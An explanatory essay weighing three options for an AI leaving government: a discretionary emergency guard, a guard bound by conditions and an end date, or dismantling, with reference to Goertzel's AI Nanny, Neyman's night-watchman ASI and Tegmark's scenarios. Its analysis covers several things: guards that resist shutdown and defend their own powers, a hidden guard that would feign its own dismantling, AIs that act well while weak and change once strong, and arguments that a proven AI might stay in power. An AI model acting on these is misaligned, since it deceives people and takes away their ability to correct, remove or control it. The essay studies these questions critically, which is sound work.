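# Should an AI that gives up governing keep the power to intervene in emergencies?

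## The choice an AI faces when it stops governing

The problem of AI withdrawal is what an AI should leave behind when it hands the government of a society back to people. The AI could keep the power to step in if people failed to stop a catastrophe. It could tie that power to conditions set in advance. Or it could dismantle itself and leave people to face the future without it.

The problem is hypothetical because no AI in late 2026 has the power to govern a society against its will. The companies that build the most capable systems can still switch them off, retrain them or decline to release them, and police, courts and armies still answer to people. Whether any AI could reach such a position is an open question, and pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* sets out to judge the plausibility of each proposed route. Evidence on the choice therefore has to come from philosophy,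 human powers that reserved rights when they withdrew, safety engineering and the conduct of present AI systems, none of which closely matches the case.

### Decisive power and withdrawal

Decisive power is enough power that no person, state or other AI could stop the holder from getting its way. The nearest idea in the literature is the "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) described a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a machine, but it could also be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship.

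A related term, "decisive strategic advantage", means enough superiority to dominate the world completely. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that this may require much more than the power to destroy. For example, someone with a homemade plague might kill millions, but the police could still arrest him afterward.

In a withdrawal, an AI with decisive power stops governing and returns decisions to people. It can complete this process and keep all of its decisive power. In terms of Bostrom's two powers, an AI that no longer sets taxes or draws boundaries has given up control of its domain, but it may still be able to defeat anyone who tries to remove it.

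Suppose an AI has run a country for thirty years. It balances the power grid second by second. It checks sewage samples, hospital records and orders placed with DNA manufacturers for signs of engineered diseases. It settles disputes, from contested wills to quarrels between provinces over river water, and nobody inside or outside the country is powerful enough to overturn its rulings. By most measures the thirty years have gone well. Now the AI is handing this work back to people over five years. Engineers are taking back the control rooms, human judges are reopening the courts, and the health ministry is hiring its own epidemiologists, few of whom have ever done the work without the AI.

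### Three ways to leave

A backstop is any capacity left in place after the AI withdraws to stop a catastrophe that people fail to stop. Unrecoverable catastrophes, such as extinction or permanent tyranny, matter most here because a society cannot rebuild after them. A long blackout in the example country would be terrible, but the engineers would learn from it, which no one could do after extinction.

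In a discretionary backstop, the AI decides when and how to intervene. After it stopped governing, it would leave the ministries alone but return if it judged that an engineered virus was about to spread faster than the health ministry could contain it. One version is the hidden "Protector God" among the physicist Max Tegmark's scenarios, which Conn (2017) summarised in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*. Neyman (2025) proposed another, a peacekeeping AI, in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, but would bind it to duties agreed among states.

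A bound backstop may act only if a trigger condition, an event its makers specified beforehand, has occurred. Its makers also fix in advance what it may do and when its authority ends. In the example country, the backstop might be allowed to act if three named laboratories confirm an engineered pathogen in two provinces and the ministry has failed to contain it for fourteen days. It could then run the vaccine plants and close the airports, but it could not interfere with the courts. Its authority would end after forty years, whether or not anyone had needed it.

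Dismantling means removing the AI, its copies and its means of action so that it can never intervene again. Switching off the main machines would not be enough if a spare copy sat in a data centre abroad, or if substations still accepted the AI's override codes. Yudkowsky (2008) imagined this kind of ending in *What I Think, If Not Why*, where a beneficial AI vanishes once people no longer need it.

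### What a backstop needs, and how much of it can sleep

Both kinds of backstop need a way to see danger, a way to judge it, the means to act, and protection against someone removing any of these. The example shows why most of this apparatus cannot be switched off between emergencies.

Take the country twenty years after the handover. A small group has built a virus that spreads for two weeks before anyone falls ill.

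To detect an outbreak early, the backstop needs readings from sewage works and hospitals from before the outbreak, because an unusual signal stands out only against a record of ordinary weeks. Sensors switched on after the first deaths have no such record and start at least two weeks late. The sensors therefore have to run every day of those twenty years, monitoring people who are doing nothing wrong.

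Some system has to judge whether unusual readings come from an attack, a laboratory accident or a bad flu season, and whether the health ministry is coping, but it does not have to run continuously. A small program can compare each day's readings with a threshold and start the larger system when they cross it. Somebody has to choose the threshold, though, and a virus designed to stay under it would not trigger the larger system.

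The means of action can also sit unused for decades, as long as someone maintains them. An override code in a substation does nothing until a message uses it. But equipment wears out, and the engineers who replace the substation must install the code in the new one, perhaps without ever having seen it work.

An AI that keeps emergency powers has to protect them at all times. A group planning to release a virus has every reason to disable those powers first, and an AI that became active only at the outbreak would find its codes gone. People may also remove the powers without meaning any harm. An engineer modernising the grid might delete an override she doesn't recognise, or a parliament might vote to remove the powers and might well think it has every right to do so. The AI has to notice such attempts when they happen and be able to defeat at least some of them.

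An AI may have an incentive to preserve itself even if its designer doesn't build one in. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) restates a common concern that many objectives create this incentive. Preventing catastrophes is one such objective, because an AI can't prevent them once it has been removed.

Dormancy is therefore a matter of degree. In the example, judgement and action can stay mostly off for decades while sensing and protection run continuously. Bostrom observed that a machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions. It would still be working even when the inhabitants didn't notice it. Realistically, a dormant backstop is one that leaves people's decisions alone between emergencies.

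Designers could have the AI monitor less, but this would add risks. If the health ministry ran the sensors and passed on only its alarms, the AI would see far less of private life but would depend on the ministry to be honest and alert. If the AI checked its override codes once a year instead of constantly, an attacker would have up to a year to work unnoticed.

Protecting the backstop causes the most trouble because it affects who holds power after the AI withdraws. If citizens can remove the backstop by an ordinary vote, a faction that captures parliament can remove it too. If nobody can remove it, decisive power stays with the AI, where it has been for the past thirty years. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021) argues that a superintelligent AI that is invulnerable, irreplaceable and above the law is probably permanently uncontrollable, and that safety work should aim to keep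 such systems mortal and vulnerable. On that view, a well-protected guardian should be avoided however good its purpose. A defender of the backstop would answer that a vulnerable guardian cannot protect people from enemies who think to attack it.

### Known benevolence and apparent benevolence

How bad it is to leave a protected guardian in place depends on what the guardian is like, and arguments about this often conflate two assumptions. The first is that people know the AI is benevolent, meaning that it wants what is good for them, and know this from evidence that no deception could produce. The second is only that the AI has so far behaved as a benevolent AI would. Neyman, at least, explicitly assumes a world in which developers have largely worked out how to train AIs they can trust.

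Thirty years of good behavior would not by themselves show that an AI has good values. Yudkowsky held that testing cannot guarantee that developers have given an AI the right values. *Superintelligence 13* (Grace, 2014), a summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, likewise reports that developers cannot rely on watching how an AI behaves. The usual worry is that an AI behaves well while it is weak and changes once it is strong.

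The worry that an AI is only pretending to behave well applies less to the departing AI than to a system in a laboratory. For thirty years nobody could have stopped it from doing as it pleased, so it had much less reason to pretend, and its record should count for more than good test results. But the AI kept the records itself, so they may be unreliable. They also cover only the situations that arose, and a flaw that appears when people start to overrule the AI would not have shown up while nobody could overrule it.

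Suppose first that people know the AI means well. A discretionary backstop then offers the most protection, since it can meet a danger that no one foresaw. Its drawbacks are honest mistakes and whatever people lose by living under a power they do not control. Binding the AI to set trigger conditions limits its errors and lets people know in advance what it may do to them, but a capable and well-meaning AI would then have to stand by during a catastrophe that met none of the conditions. Dismantling gives up all of the protection in exchange for independence. Anyone who defends it under this assumption has to hold that independence is worth a greater chance of ruin, because they can no longer appeal to doubts about the AI.

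The comparison changes if the AI only appears benevolent. A discretionary backstop then does nothing to limit the harm it can do. Bostrom points out that when a single state goes bad, rivals may overtake it, neighbours may invade and some of its people may leave. None of those remedies is available against a bad singleton, a single agency with power over the whole civilisation. A bound backstop limits the damage if the AI is unable to break the limits, rather than merely having promised to keep them. Dismantling the AI ends the danger from it entirely if it is really carried out. But if a hidden copy survives, people are worse off than they would have been under an open backstop, because they are no longer watching for the danger.

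The choice can do little about a hostile AI with decisive power, which will not let any arrangement constrain it and would presumably announce whichever one people found most reassuring. The choice matters more if an AI's values are slightly wrong without its knowing, if they drift during a century of standing by, or if a faction learns to steer it. It also matters if the AI is benevolent but cannot prove it. Such an AI may be confident that it would use a discretionary backstop safely, but the people it is leaving have no way to share that confidence, and it has to decide whose view of the risk should count.

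### What "tripwire" means here

A trigger condition for an AI to intervene can also be called a tripwire, but in AI safety that word already refers to a way of deciding when to shut an AI down. *Superintelligence*, as Grace summarises it, describes a tripwire as a test that the AI does not know about, and the AI's keepers shut it down if it crosses some boundary. LessWrong's *Tripwire* entry describes an automatic version, a mechanism that turns the AI off when it detects signs of misalignment, meaning aims at odds with those its makers intended.

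The term "tripwire" has since spread. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, propose AIs whose goal is to be shut down, and argue that an AI's pursuit of that goal would serve as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) explains that in company safety policies, the word can mean a capability dangerous enough to call for stronger safeguards once an AI reaches it.

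In the debate over backstops, a tripwire is a condition that activates an AI rather than shutting it down. When a shutdown tripwire is triggered by mistake, the system stops working and engineers investigate. If a backstop's tripwire is triggered when there is no catastrophe, a very powerful AI could intervene anyway, for example by closing the airports of a healthy country.

### The four disputed questions

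The case for each of the three choices turns on how one answers these:

1. Does power that nobody uses still make people unfree, as it must if freedom requires the absence of domination, which is being subject to a power to interfere that one does not control, whether or not anyone uses it?
2. What does a standing rescuer do to the skill, caution and self-reliance of the people it protects?
3. Can an AI bind or dismantle itself in a way that people much less capable than it is can check?
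4. How high must the annual hazard be, that is, the chance per year of an unrecoverable catastrophe, before the protection is worth the danger that the backstop itself adds?

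## The case for a dormant guard that uses its own judgement

Nobody can learn from an unrecoverable catastrophe, so a society that governs itself has to prevent every one, including the first. Defenders of a guard that uses its own judgement think people will eventually fail at this. They want an AI with decisive power to be ready to intervene when they do, and to decide for itself what counts as an emergency.

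### Destruction in fewer hands

The best-known reason to expect failure comes from Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. In a WIRED interview, *Technology That Could End Humanity* (2019), he compared invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. The hypothesis is that the urn also contains a black ball, a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that discovers it.

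Bostrom uses "by default" to mean unless the society has left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop crimes before they happen, states cannot reliably act together, and a few people will always want to do terrible things. In one of his thought experiments, "easy nukes", the laws of physics allow anyone to build a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. The threat of punishment would deter almost everyone, but the few it failed to deter would destroy cities. Bostrom concludes that stabilising such a world would take far more preventive policing and global governance than exist today.

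Some made-up numbers show why ordinary policing would not be enough. Suppose a million people could build a weapon that ends civilisation, and one in a million of them tries to each year. If the police stop 99 of every 100 attempts, the chance of ruin is 1 per cent a year, or about 63 per cent over a century. If the knowledge spreads to ten million people and the police get no better, the chance of ruin within thirty years is about 95 per cent. With the original million people and a backstop that catches 99 of every 100 attempts the police miss, the chance of ruin over a century falls from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent.

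In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) argued that advancing technology lets people do more damage with less money, education and intelligence, while governments become less able to monitor what everyone is building. He saw no practical way to halt the advance, because if one country stopped, its rivals would see an opportunity.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he says he has yet to see a data series showing this trend, whether with guns, germs, hacking or anything else, and points out that Bostrom does not claim our world is in fact vulnerable. He also worries that reasoning from extreme cases leads to bad policy, as lawyers say it leads to bad law.

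A defender of the backstop can fairly answer that a black ball need not follow a trend, so the record might look reassuring until the year someone draws one. But this reply weakens the case in another way, because if past data cannot count against the danger, we cannot use them to estimate its size either. Bostrom's argument shows that a guard could be worth having, but to know whether one is, we would also need the annual hazard, which it does not supply.

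### Why a list would not be enough

The argument for letting the AI use its own judgement is that the worst catastrophes will probably be ones that nobody listed in advance. A large danger alone wouldn't justify this, because the AI might be able to guard against it under fixed rules.

Suppose the example country had chosen the bound backstop described earlier, which waits for three named laboratories to confirm an engineered pathogen. Anyone planning an attack could read its conditions and design an organism that the laboratories' tests do not recognise, or burn down one of the laboratories first. They could also release a fungus that kills every kind of grain instead of a human disease.

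Permanent tyranny is even harder to put on a list of trigger conditions. A president might postpone an election because of a real flood, replace three judges who were due to retire, and buy a surveillance system that the police had wanted for years. Each step could be lawful and have a decent reason. No single step would make a good trigger, but someone watching all of them might see that they were leading to tyranny.

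People prepare for the dangers they list, with vaccines, inspections or spare parts. The dangers that get past them will therefore tend to be ones they didn't list, and a guard limited to the same list would miss those too.

If the drafters added a general clause allowing the AI to act against "any grave threat to the survival of the country", somebody would have to decide which threats are grave enough. If the AI decides, the backstop becomes discretionary. If people decide, the AI cannot act when they are deceived, divided or dead.

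This argument depends heavily on the AI's judgement in situations it never faced during its thirty years in office. Its record is least informative for those situations, and nobody could check its reasoning in the hours available. A defender would say that a human cabinet would be just as untested and much slower.

Defenders also point out that a departing AI would not be gaining any power. Keeping it as a guard continues a risk that people have survived for thirty years, whereas dismantling it would leave them to face other dangers alone for the first time. They could also dismantle the guard later, but could not restore it in the middle of an emergency. This is a good argument for waiting a few years before dismantling it. The argument weakens over decades, because even a small yearly chance of the guard going wrong adds up, and it fails if the guard would refuse to be dismantled.

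### Goertzel's AI Nanny

Several writers have described guards roughly like this, though none was writing about an AI retiring from government. Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed a system about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, command a huge force of robots, and be connected to factories, buildings and self-driving cars. Its goals would include ending disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of common goods. It would also block any technology that threatened its ability to do its work.

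Goertzel proposed that the Nanny be strongly inhibited from changing its own goals, from rapidly increasing its intelligence, and from doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. The last restraint would stop it from doing unpopular things in secret, if it guessed public opinion correctly, but would not require it to tell anyone or hold a vote.

The Nanny would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. People would use that time to work out what kind of successor they want. If they still don't know by then, he suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of hundred years. Goertzel chose the metaphor because a nanny looks after children while they grow up and then goes away, but his plan does not require control to return to humans at any point.

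He is candid about the risks. When asked what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw shortly after launch, when nobody could undo the mistake, he answers "Oops." He calls the idea odious, but he thinks government is odious too and that people need it anyway.

*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) reports Muehlhauser and Salamon's criticism that making the Nanny safe would mean solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. The paper adds that the proposal doesn't explain how the Nanny would get its power, and that creating it might take a world government. An AI that has governed for thirty years already has that power, but the safety problem remains.

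Turchin and colleagues also describe simpler AI nannies. The simplest is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. Another is a police force of many narrow AIs. They suggest that a weaker system might be strong enough to control dangerous research and still weak enough for people to control. That may be a sensible compromise for enforcing a ban, but a system too limited to threaten its makers is also less likely to recognise a danger they hadn't thought of, which is much of the reason to have a guard that uses its own judgement.

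### Guards that people know about and guards that hide

Two of the scenarios in Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* come closer to a dormant guard. In Conn's summary, the "gatekeeper" is a superintelligent AI that aims to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. People keep helper robots slightly less intelligent than humans, and some people merge with machines, but technological progress stays blocked forever. The "protector god" does far more, because it tries to maximise human happiness. It intervenes only in ways that let people go on feeling in control of their own destiny, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists.

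The gatekeeper's job is so narrow that it would do nothing about an engineered plague unless the plague somehow threatened to produce a rival AI. It doesn't need to hide, and would probably do better in the open, since researchers who knew about it would have little reason to begin a project it was bound to stop. The protector god has to stay hidden because part of its purpose is to preserve a feeling that open intervention would destroy.

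Secrecy has practical drawbacks for a guard. A hidden guard deters nobody, so it has to defeat attacks that a known guard might have prevented. People who don't know about the guard also can't agree to it, complain about its mistakes or ask it to leave.

In a withdrawal, secrecy would also require a lie. Everyone in the example country knows about the AI, because it ran their courts and power grid for thirty years. To become a protector god, it would have to pretend to dismantle itself and then keep guarding people who believed it was gone. Even if it never harmed anyone, it would have deceived them about who holds the most power in their country while claiming to give that power back. This is hard to describe as handing over government, though someone might still defend it as the kindest arrangement.

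### The night-watchman proposal

The most detailed proposal for an open guard is Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025). ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, and "night-watchman" comes from the night-watchman state, a term the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised for a government that protects people from violence and theft and does almost nothing else. Neyman, who works on AI alignment, later learned that Eric Drexler and David Dalrymple had been thinking about a very similar idea in 2022.

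Neyman imagines a world where states such as the US and China are racing to build the first superintelligence and may go to war over it. They agree instead to build one together, write down its duties and check that nobody has hidden a back door in it. Its main duty is to keep the peace by preventing invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, while leaving individual murders to ordinary police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the AI would first warn Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the AI would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

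Neyman also wants the guard to stop countries from claiming large parts of space before people understand what they would be signing away, to prevent extortion in negotiations between states, and to stop anyone from using AI to make an authoritarian government permanent. He describes the surveillance as minimally intrusive. He thinks an invasion would be easy to spot and bioterrorism somewhat harder, though he guesses it would still not be very hard.

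The watchman would also stop anyone from building a comparable superintelligence, either by blocking the training of dangerous systems or by auditing them. It would keep improving itself so that other AIs could safely become more capable. It would resist any attempt to shut it down or change its aims except through procedures agreed when it was created. Neyman thinks amending its duties or retiring it should probably require a consensus of the world's major powers. The rules should not name those powers, because they may be different in a century.

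This guard has a limited purpose but still acts largely at its own discretion. "Prevent large-scale bioterrorism" gives it a duty without specifying what should trigger action, so it has to decide when a laboratory has become a threat and what to do about it. For unclear cases, Neyman suggests consulting a human panel or having the AI simulate one and follow the agreement it would reach. He also suggests having one system decide on an action, another check that the action is within the guard's authority, and a third carry it out. This might catch a mistake by the first system, but it would help less if all three had been trained in the same way and shared the same flaw.

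The comparison with withdrawal fails on the question of consent. The major powers would agree to the night watchman before it had any power over them, and any of them could leave the talks. A departing AI already holds decisive power when it asks whether people want it to stay on as a guard. If people agreed, it would be hard to tell whether they had felt able to refuse.

### How much of the guard would sleep

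None of these guards could stay dormant for long. Goertzel's Nanny is the least dormant because it would manage the world's resources as well as its dangers, which is closer to the AI's thirty years in office than to its retirement. The protector god would be active all the time, but out of sight. The night watchman is closest to the backstop described earlier, but even in its case, only its means of action would be idle between emergencies.

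The easier a weapon is to make, the more closely the guard would have to watch ordinary life. It could watch for an invasion by monitoring tanks and airfields, but to watch for a virus that someone could build in a kitchen, it would have to monitor people's homes.

Commenters on Neyman's post argued about whether this could be tolerable. One proposed an investigator that looked only for self-replicating weapons and was strictly forbidden to reveal anything else. A human inspector cannot forget an affair or a tax fraud he happens to see, but an AI could have its memory wiped after each search, leaving only a report about weapons. Another commenter replied that people would have no reason to believe the searches were only for weapons, and that once people had accepted them, someone would be tempted to use them for other things. The memory wipe addresses part of the privacy worry but not this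 second objection, because whoever controls the investigator can change what goes into the report.

Enforcing the ban on rivals would take even more constant work. A guard that allowed someone else to build a stronger AI could no longer protect anyone. It would therefore have to know about every large training run and might, as Neyman says, have to oversee the training closely. It would also have to decide whether to keep getting more capable itself. Goertzel's Nanny would hardly improve, so it would have to hold everyone else back, and Tegmark's gatekeeper would block progress forever for much the same reason. Neyman's watchman would improve continuously, which would let other people's AIs improve too. But it would gain resources and ability every year, perhaps by trading in the world economy, as Neyman suggests. After a century it might be far more powerful than the AI that people had agreed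 to leave in place.

Under either choice, the guard would hardly be dormant. One commenter struggled to believe in an AI that was "in charge of the world, but also really chill". That doubt may be too hasty, since a fire service also works every day without running anyone's life. But unlike the guard, a fire service doesn't decide who may build another one, and a parliament can abolish it.

A guard with a narrower job would stay dormant more of the time. Another of Neyman's commenters described a "Guardian AI" that would prevent only rival self-improving AIs and self-replicating weapons, and warned that general peacekeeping raises much harder questions. A peacekeeping AI would have to decide, for example, whether Beijing was invading Taiwan if it sent police there to make arrests, or whose side to take if a state began killing an ethnic minority and the minority tried to secede. These are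 political questions, and an AI that answered them with force would be governing again. The argument from unlisted dangers supports letting the guard judge whether something threatens extinction or permanent tyranny, and how to stop it, without giving it any wider authority to settle disputes.

### Why stop at catastrophes?

Some people would reject the line between catastrophes and ordinary politics, because they think a capable and trustworthy AI should not withdraw at all. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest essay for Forethought, argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect carefully on ethics. It argues that such AIs could be more virtuous than people, far better at difficult decisions and fast enough for a world that changes quickly. It also argues that keeping a human veto would make things worse,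 much as letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would. Its demanding conditions for a handoff include strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming and a record of good decisions where less was at stake. An early handoff would ideally include a legal process through which people could take power back. The essay does not claim that an AI already in power may refuse to return it, but its reasons, if they are right, would also be reasons for a ruling AI with a proven record to stay.

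Defenders of a discretionary backstop trust the AI's judgement enough to let it override a government during the worst emergency in the country's history, so they need a reason not to trust it with the budget. The best reason is that people can recover from a bad budget but not from extinction. After a bad budget, voters can replace the government and repeal the law, and they may get better at governing by doing so. On this view, the AI should step in only where human mistakes would be irreversible, even if it would make much better decisions than people about everything else.

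Bentham's Bulldog would probably answer that some moral mistakes are final too. One worry in the essay is that people might spread factory farming across the galaxy, or create enormous numbers of digital minds and ignore their suffering. An AI that shared this worry and had the authority to prevent any irreversible disaster could find grounds to intervene in farming, immigration, or almost any decision with lasting effects. So a discretionary backstop needs a narrow definition of catastrophe and an AI that will keep to it even when it is sure people are making a terrible mistake of some other kind.

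### Who can send the guard away

Goertzel assumes in his metaphor that the children will grow up. Parents can expect this because they have seen other children grow up, but nobody has seen a society outgrow its need for a guard like this one. People would have to decide for themselves when they were ready to do without it, and under Neyman's rule the major powers would decide by consensus.

One commenter on Neyman's post saw a difficulty in that rule. What each side can get in a negotiation depends on its fallback if the talks fail, known as its best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA). War is the last resort in international politics today, and states make concessions partly to avoid it. A guard that prevents war removes that fallback, so what each side can get would depend heavily on what replaces it. The commenter thought that on Earth the new fallback could reasonably be existing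 property rights without war. A fallback is much harder to choose for things that nobody owns yet, such as resources in space. And if a major power expected to do badly under the new fallback, it might refuse to accept the guard.

The same problem could arise inside the example country. Suppose the AI stays on as a guard, prevents armed conflict between the provinces, and will retire only when all of them agree. The upstream province takes most of the river water under a settlement that the AI imposed years ago. The downstream provinces now want to retire the guard and renegotiate. If the guard retired, the upstream province would have to worry about sabotage of its dams and might offer a compromise. The guard removes that worry, so the province votes no every year and keeps the water. The guard stays, although most of the country wants it gone and the AI may be willing to leave.

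The country could let a majority of provinces retire the guard, though a faction could then win that majority before seizing power. Or it could change what happens when the talks fail, so that the guard's authority ends on a fixed date unless the provinces vote to renew it. Provinces that wanted to keep the guard would then have to win the others' agreement, and the upstream province might have to offer some water in exchange.

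## The case for a guard bound by conditions, limits and an end date

Defenders of a bound guard want a fixed end date and two other limits: a short list of events that allow it to act, and a short list of things it may then do. They accept that the guard will do nothing during some disasters because nobody put them on the list, but in return people can predict its behaviour.

### A power people can plan around

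Yudkowsky made the underlying argument in 2009, while asking how a superintelligence could help people without taking over their lives. He began with the legal principle that courts follow earlier decisions even when a later judge might know better. He had thought this was reverence for the past until he learned the usual justification, that people can sign contracts and make plans only if they know roughly how a court will rule.

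He expected people to pray to anything that resembled a god. But nobody prays to gravity to spare an aeroplane, because engineers know it acts the same way on every aeroplane and design around it. So the least harmful help he could think of was to give the world better rules, stable and simple enough for people to use for their own ends, and not to meddle further.

Suppose a firm in the example country wants to build a laboratory that grows dangerous viruses to test vaccines. Under a bound backstop, its directors can read the trigger conditions and see that research alone meets none of them. Under a discretionary backstop, they have to guess how an AI much cleverer than they are will judge the laboratory ten years from now. They might drop the project even though the AI would never have objected.

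A guard free to decide when to intervene would also draw appeals from both sides of politics. The opposition would try to convince it that the government was sliding into tyranny, the government would try to convince it that the opposition was plotting a coup, and both would have less reason to convince the voters.

Yudkowsky also described how help can stop a person's choices from making a difference. An AI foresees that a man will earn $999,750, wants him to have at least a million, and gives him $250. If he had stayed in bed, the AI would have given him the whole million, so his work made no difference to where he ended up. If the AI had a general policy of giving him a flat million, it would have helped him far more, and every dollar he earned would still have added to the total. A guard that corrects whatever it dislikes is much like the AI that tops up his earnings. If the guard instead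 acts only when conditions fall below a published threshold, people still decide everything above it.

Fixed terms also make misconduct easier to spot. If the guard may only close airports and run vaccine plants, everyone can see that it has broken its terms if it removes a judge. A guard with discretion could call the removal a necessary precaution, and nobody could show otherwise. This matters most if the AI only appears benevolent. However, spotting a breach does not stop it, and the whole argument assumes that the AI cannot simply ignore its terms.

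The guard's terms must also be short enough for one person to know. Yudkowsky conceded that modern legal systems fail his own test because no single person can know all the regulations, and a guard bound by nine hundred pages of conditions would fail it for the same reason.

### What the conditions should name

Most countries already have rules of this kind for their own governments. According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, about 90 per cent of constitutions have emergency provisions, which set out who may declare an emergency, when they may do so, and who then has which powers. Anyone drafting rules for an AI's emergency powers would have to answer the same questions.

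The drafters could define an emergency by its causes, such as an engineered pathogen, or by its effects, such as deaths running at three times the normal rate for ten days in two provinces. If they name only causes, the guard can't act against a threat they did not imagine. Naming effects avoids much of this problem, because an unknown virus and an unknown poison would both raise the death rate. But a heatwave might raise it too, and by the time deaths rise that far, it may be too late to act.

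A useful trigger has to fire while there is still time to prevent the harm. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the situations in which nothing has gone wrong yet from the smaller set in which the system can still prevent a failure. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not crashed, but it can't brake in time. If *v* is the car's speed, *d* its distance from the wall and *a* its strongest braking, it can stop in time only if *v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

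The example country's conditions may fail this test. They make the guard wait until the health ministry has failed to contain an outbreak for fourteen days. If infections double every three days, 4,000 infections become about 100,000 in that time. To choose a sensible delay, the drafters need to know how fast the danger grows and how fast the guard can work. They can estimate both for a flu-like virus, but not for a danger that nobody has seen. Binding the guard therefore works best against hazards that people already understand fairly well.

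Binding the guard works worst against tyranny. One commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* doubted that anyone could describe international politics in simple rules without loopholes, and domestic politics is no easier. A crude condition, such as six years without a national election, would catch an open dictatorship but miss one that held rigged votes. Defenders of binding could reasonably leave tyranny off the list of emergencies, but the guard would then offer no protection against one of the two clearest examples of an unrecoverable catastrophe.

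They could also split the guard up. Neyman suggested separate systems for separate dangers, with one watching for biological threats and another for unsafe AI. Each could then have its own conditions and end date, and a mistake in one system's terms would not have to affect the others.

### Who confirms the alarm

If the AI alone decides whether a condition has been met, it regains much of the discretion the conditions were meant to remove. In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2026) explains why this is dangerous even if the AI means well. When one actor is enough to bring about an outcome, a single dissenter can do so even if 99 per cent of people think it a mistake. He wants superintelligent AIs to seek support from others, including other AIs designed differently, before they act. Requiring outside confirmation that a condition has been met would make seeking such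 support mandatory.

How much confirmation is needed depends on how rare real catastrophes are. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 6,000 each month, or about 0.2 per cent a year. A detector catches 95 per cent of catastrophes and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the months without one. Over 6,000 months we would expect one catastrophe, which the detector would probably catch, and about six false alarms. So only about one alarm in seven would be real:

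(0.95 × 1/6,000) ÷ (0.95 × 1/6,000 + 0.001 × 5,999/6,000) ≈ 0.14

Over the guard's forty years of authority, there would be about an 8 per cent chance of a catastrophe and a 38 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

If two independent detectors had to agree, they would give a false alarm together only once in a million quiet months, so more than 99 per cent of joint alarms would be real. But both would detect a catastrophe only about 90 per cent of the time, so the guard would miss twice the share of catastrophes that it would with one detector.

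| Rule for raising the alarm | Catastrophes caught | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 95% | 14% |
| Either of two | 99.8% | 8% |
| Both of two | 90% | 99% |
| All of three | 86% | over 99.9% |
| Any two of three | 99% | 98% |

The example country requires all three of its laboratories to confirm an outbreak, the rule in the table most likely to miss a real one. On these numbers, requiring confirmation from any two would be much better, and that rule would still work if an attacker burned down one laboratory.

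All the rows with more than one detector assume independence: an error in one detector makes an error in another no more likely. MCAS, a safety system on the Boeing 737 MAX, had no independent check. The software pushed the nose down automatically when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one on each flight. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor in use gave false readings. MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it, and the two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing later redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and not act if they disagree.

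A second computer would not have helped if it had read the same faulty sensor. Three laboratories that buy their test kits from one manufacturer could all report a plague because of one contaminated batch. If two detectors share the cause of a tenth of their false alarms, the proportion of joint alarms that are real falls from over 99 per cent to about 60 per cent. If they share the cause of every false alarm, it falls back to one in seven.

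After a withdrawal, the most likely shared cause is the AI itself. It ran the country for thirty years, so it may have designed the laboratories' instruments, written their software and trained their staff. Independent confirmation would require at least some equipment that the AI did not help create, perhaps from abroad. The arithmetic also applies only to accidental errors, and an attacker who wanted the guard to close the airports would try to fool two detectors at once.

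### What the guard may do, and when it must stop

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is a more encouraging example. It takes over a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fainted during a hard turn above Arizona. His jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force account, describes how the system rolled the jet upright, pulled it into a climb and saved him.

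Auto GCAS, a system that keeps jets from crashing into the ground, is a small example of a backstop bound by conditions. It compares the jet's predicted path with a map of the terrain. It warns the pilot first, takes over only if the pilot does nothing, and hands control back once the jet is clear. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes many systems of this type as supervisors, which leave a pilot alone in safe conditions and intervene when safety is at risk.

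The system's designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that this puts the system's main task below staying out of the pilot's way. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to getting the system accepted. One pilot warned that a single false intervention would probably make pilots switch it off and lose its protection altogether.

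Several of the detailed rules would suit a bound backstop:

- The system does nothing if a part it depends on has failed.
- The pilot can interrupt it, start it by hand or turn it off.
- It tells the pilot when it takes over and when it stops, and records every intervention.
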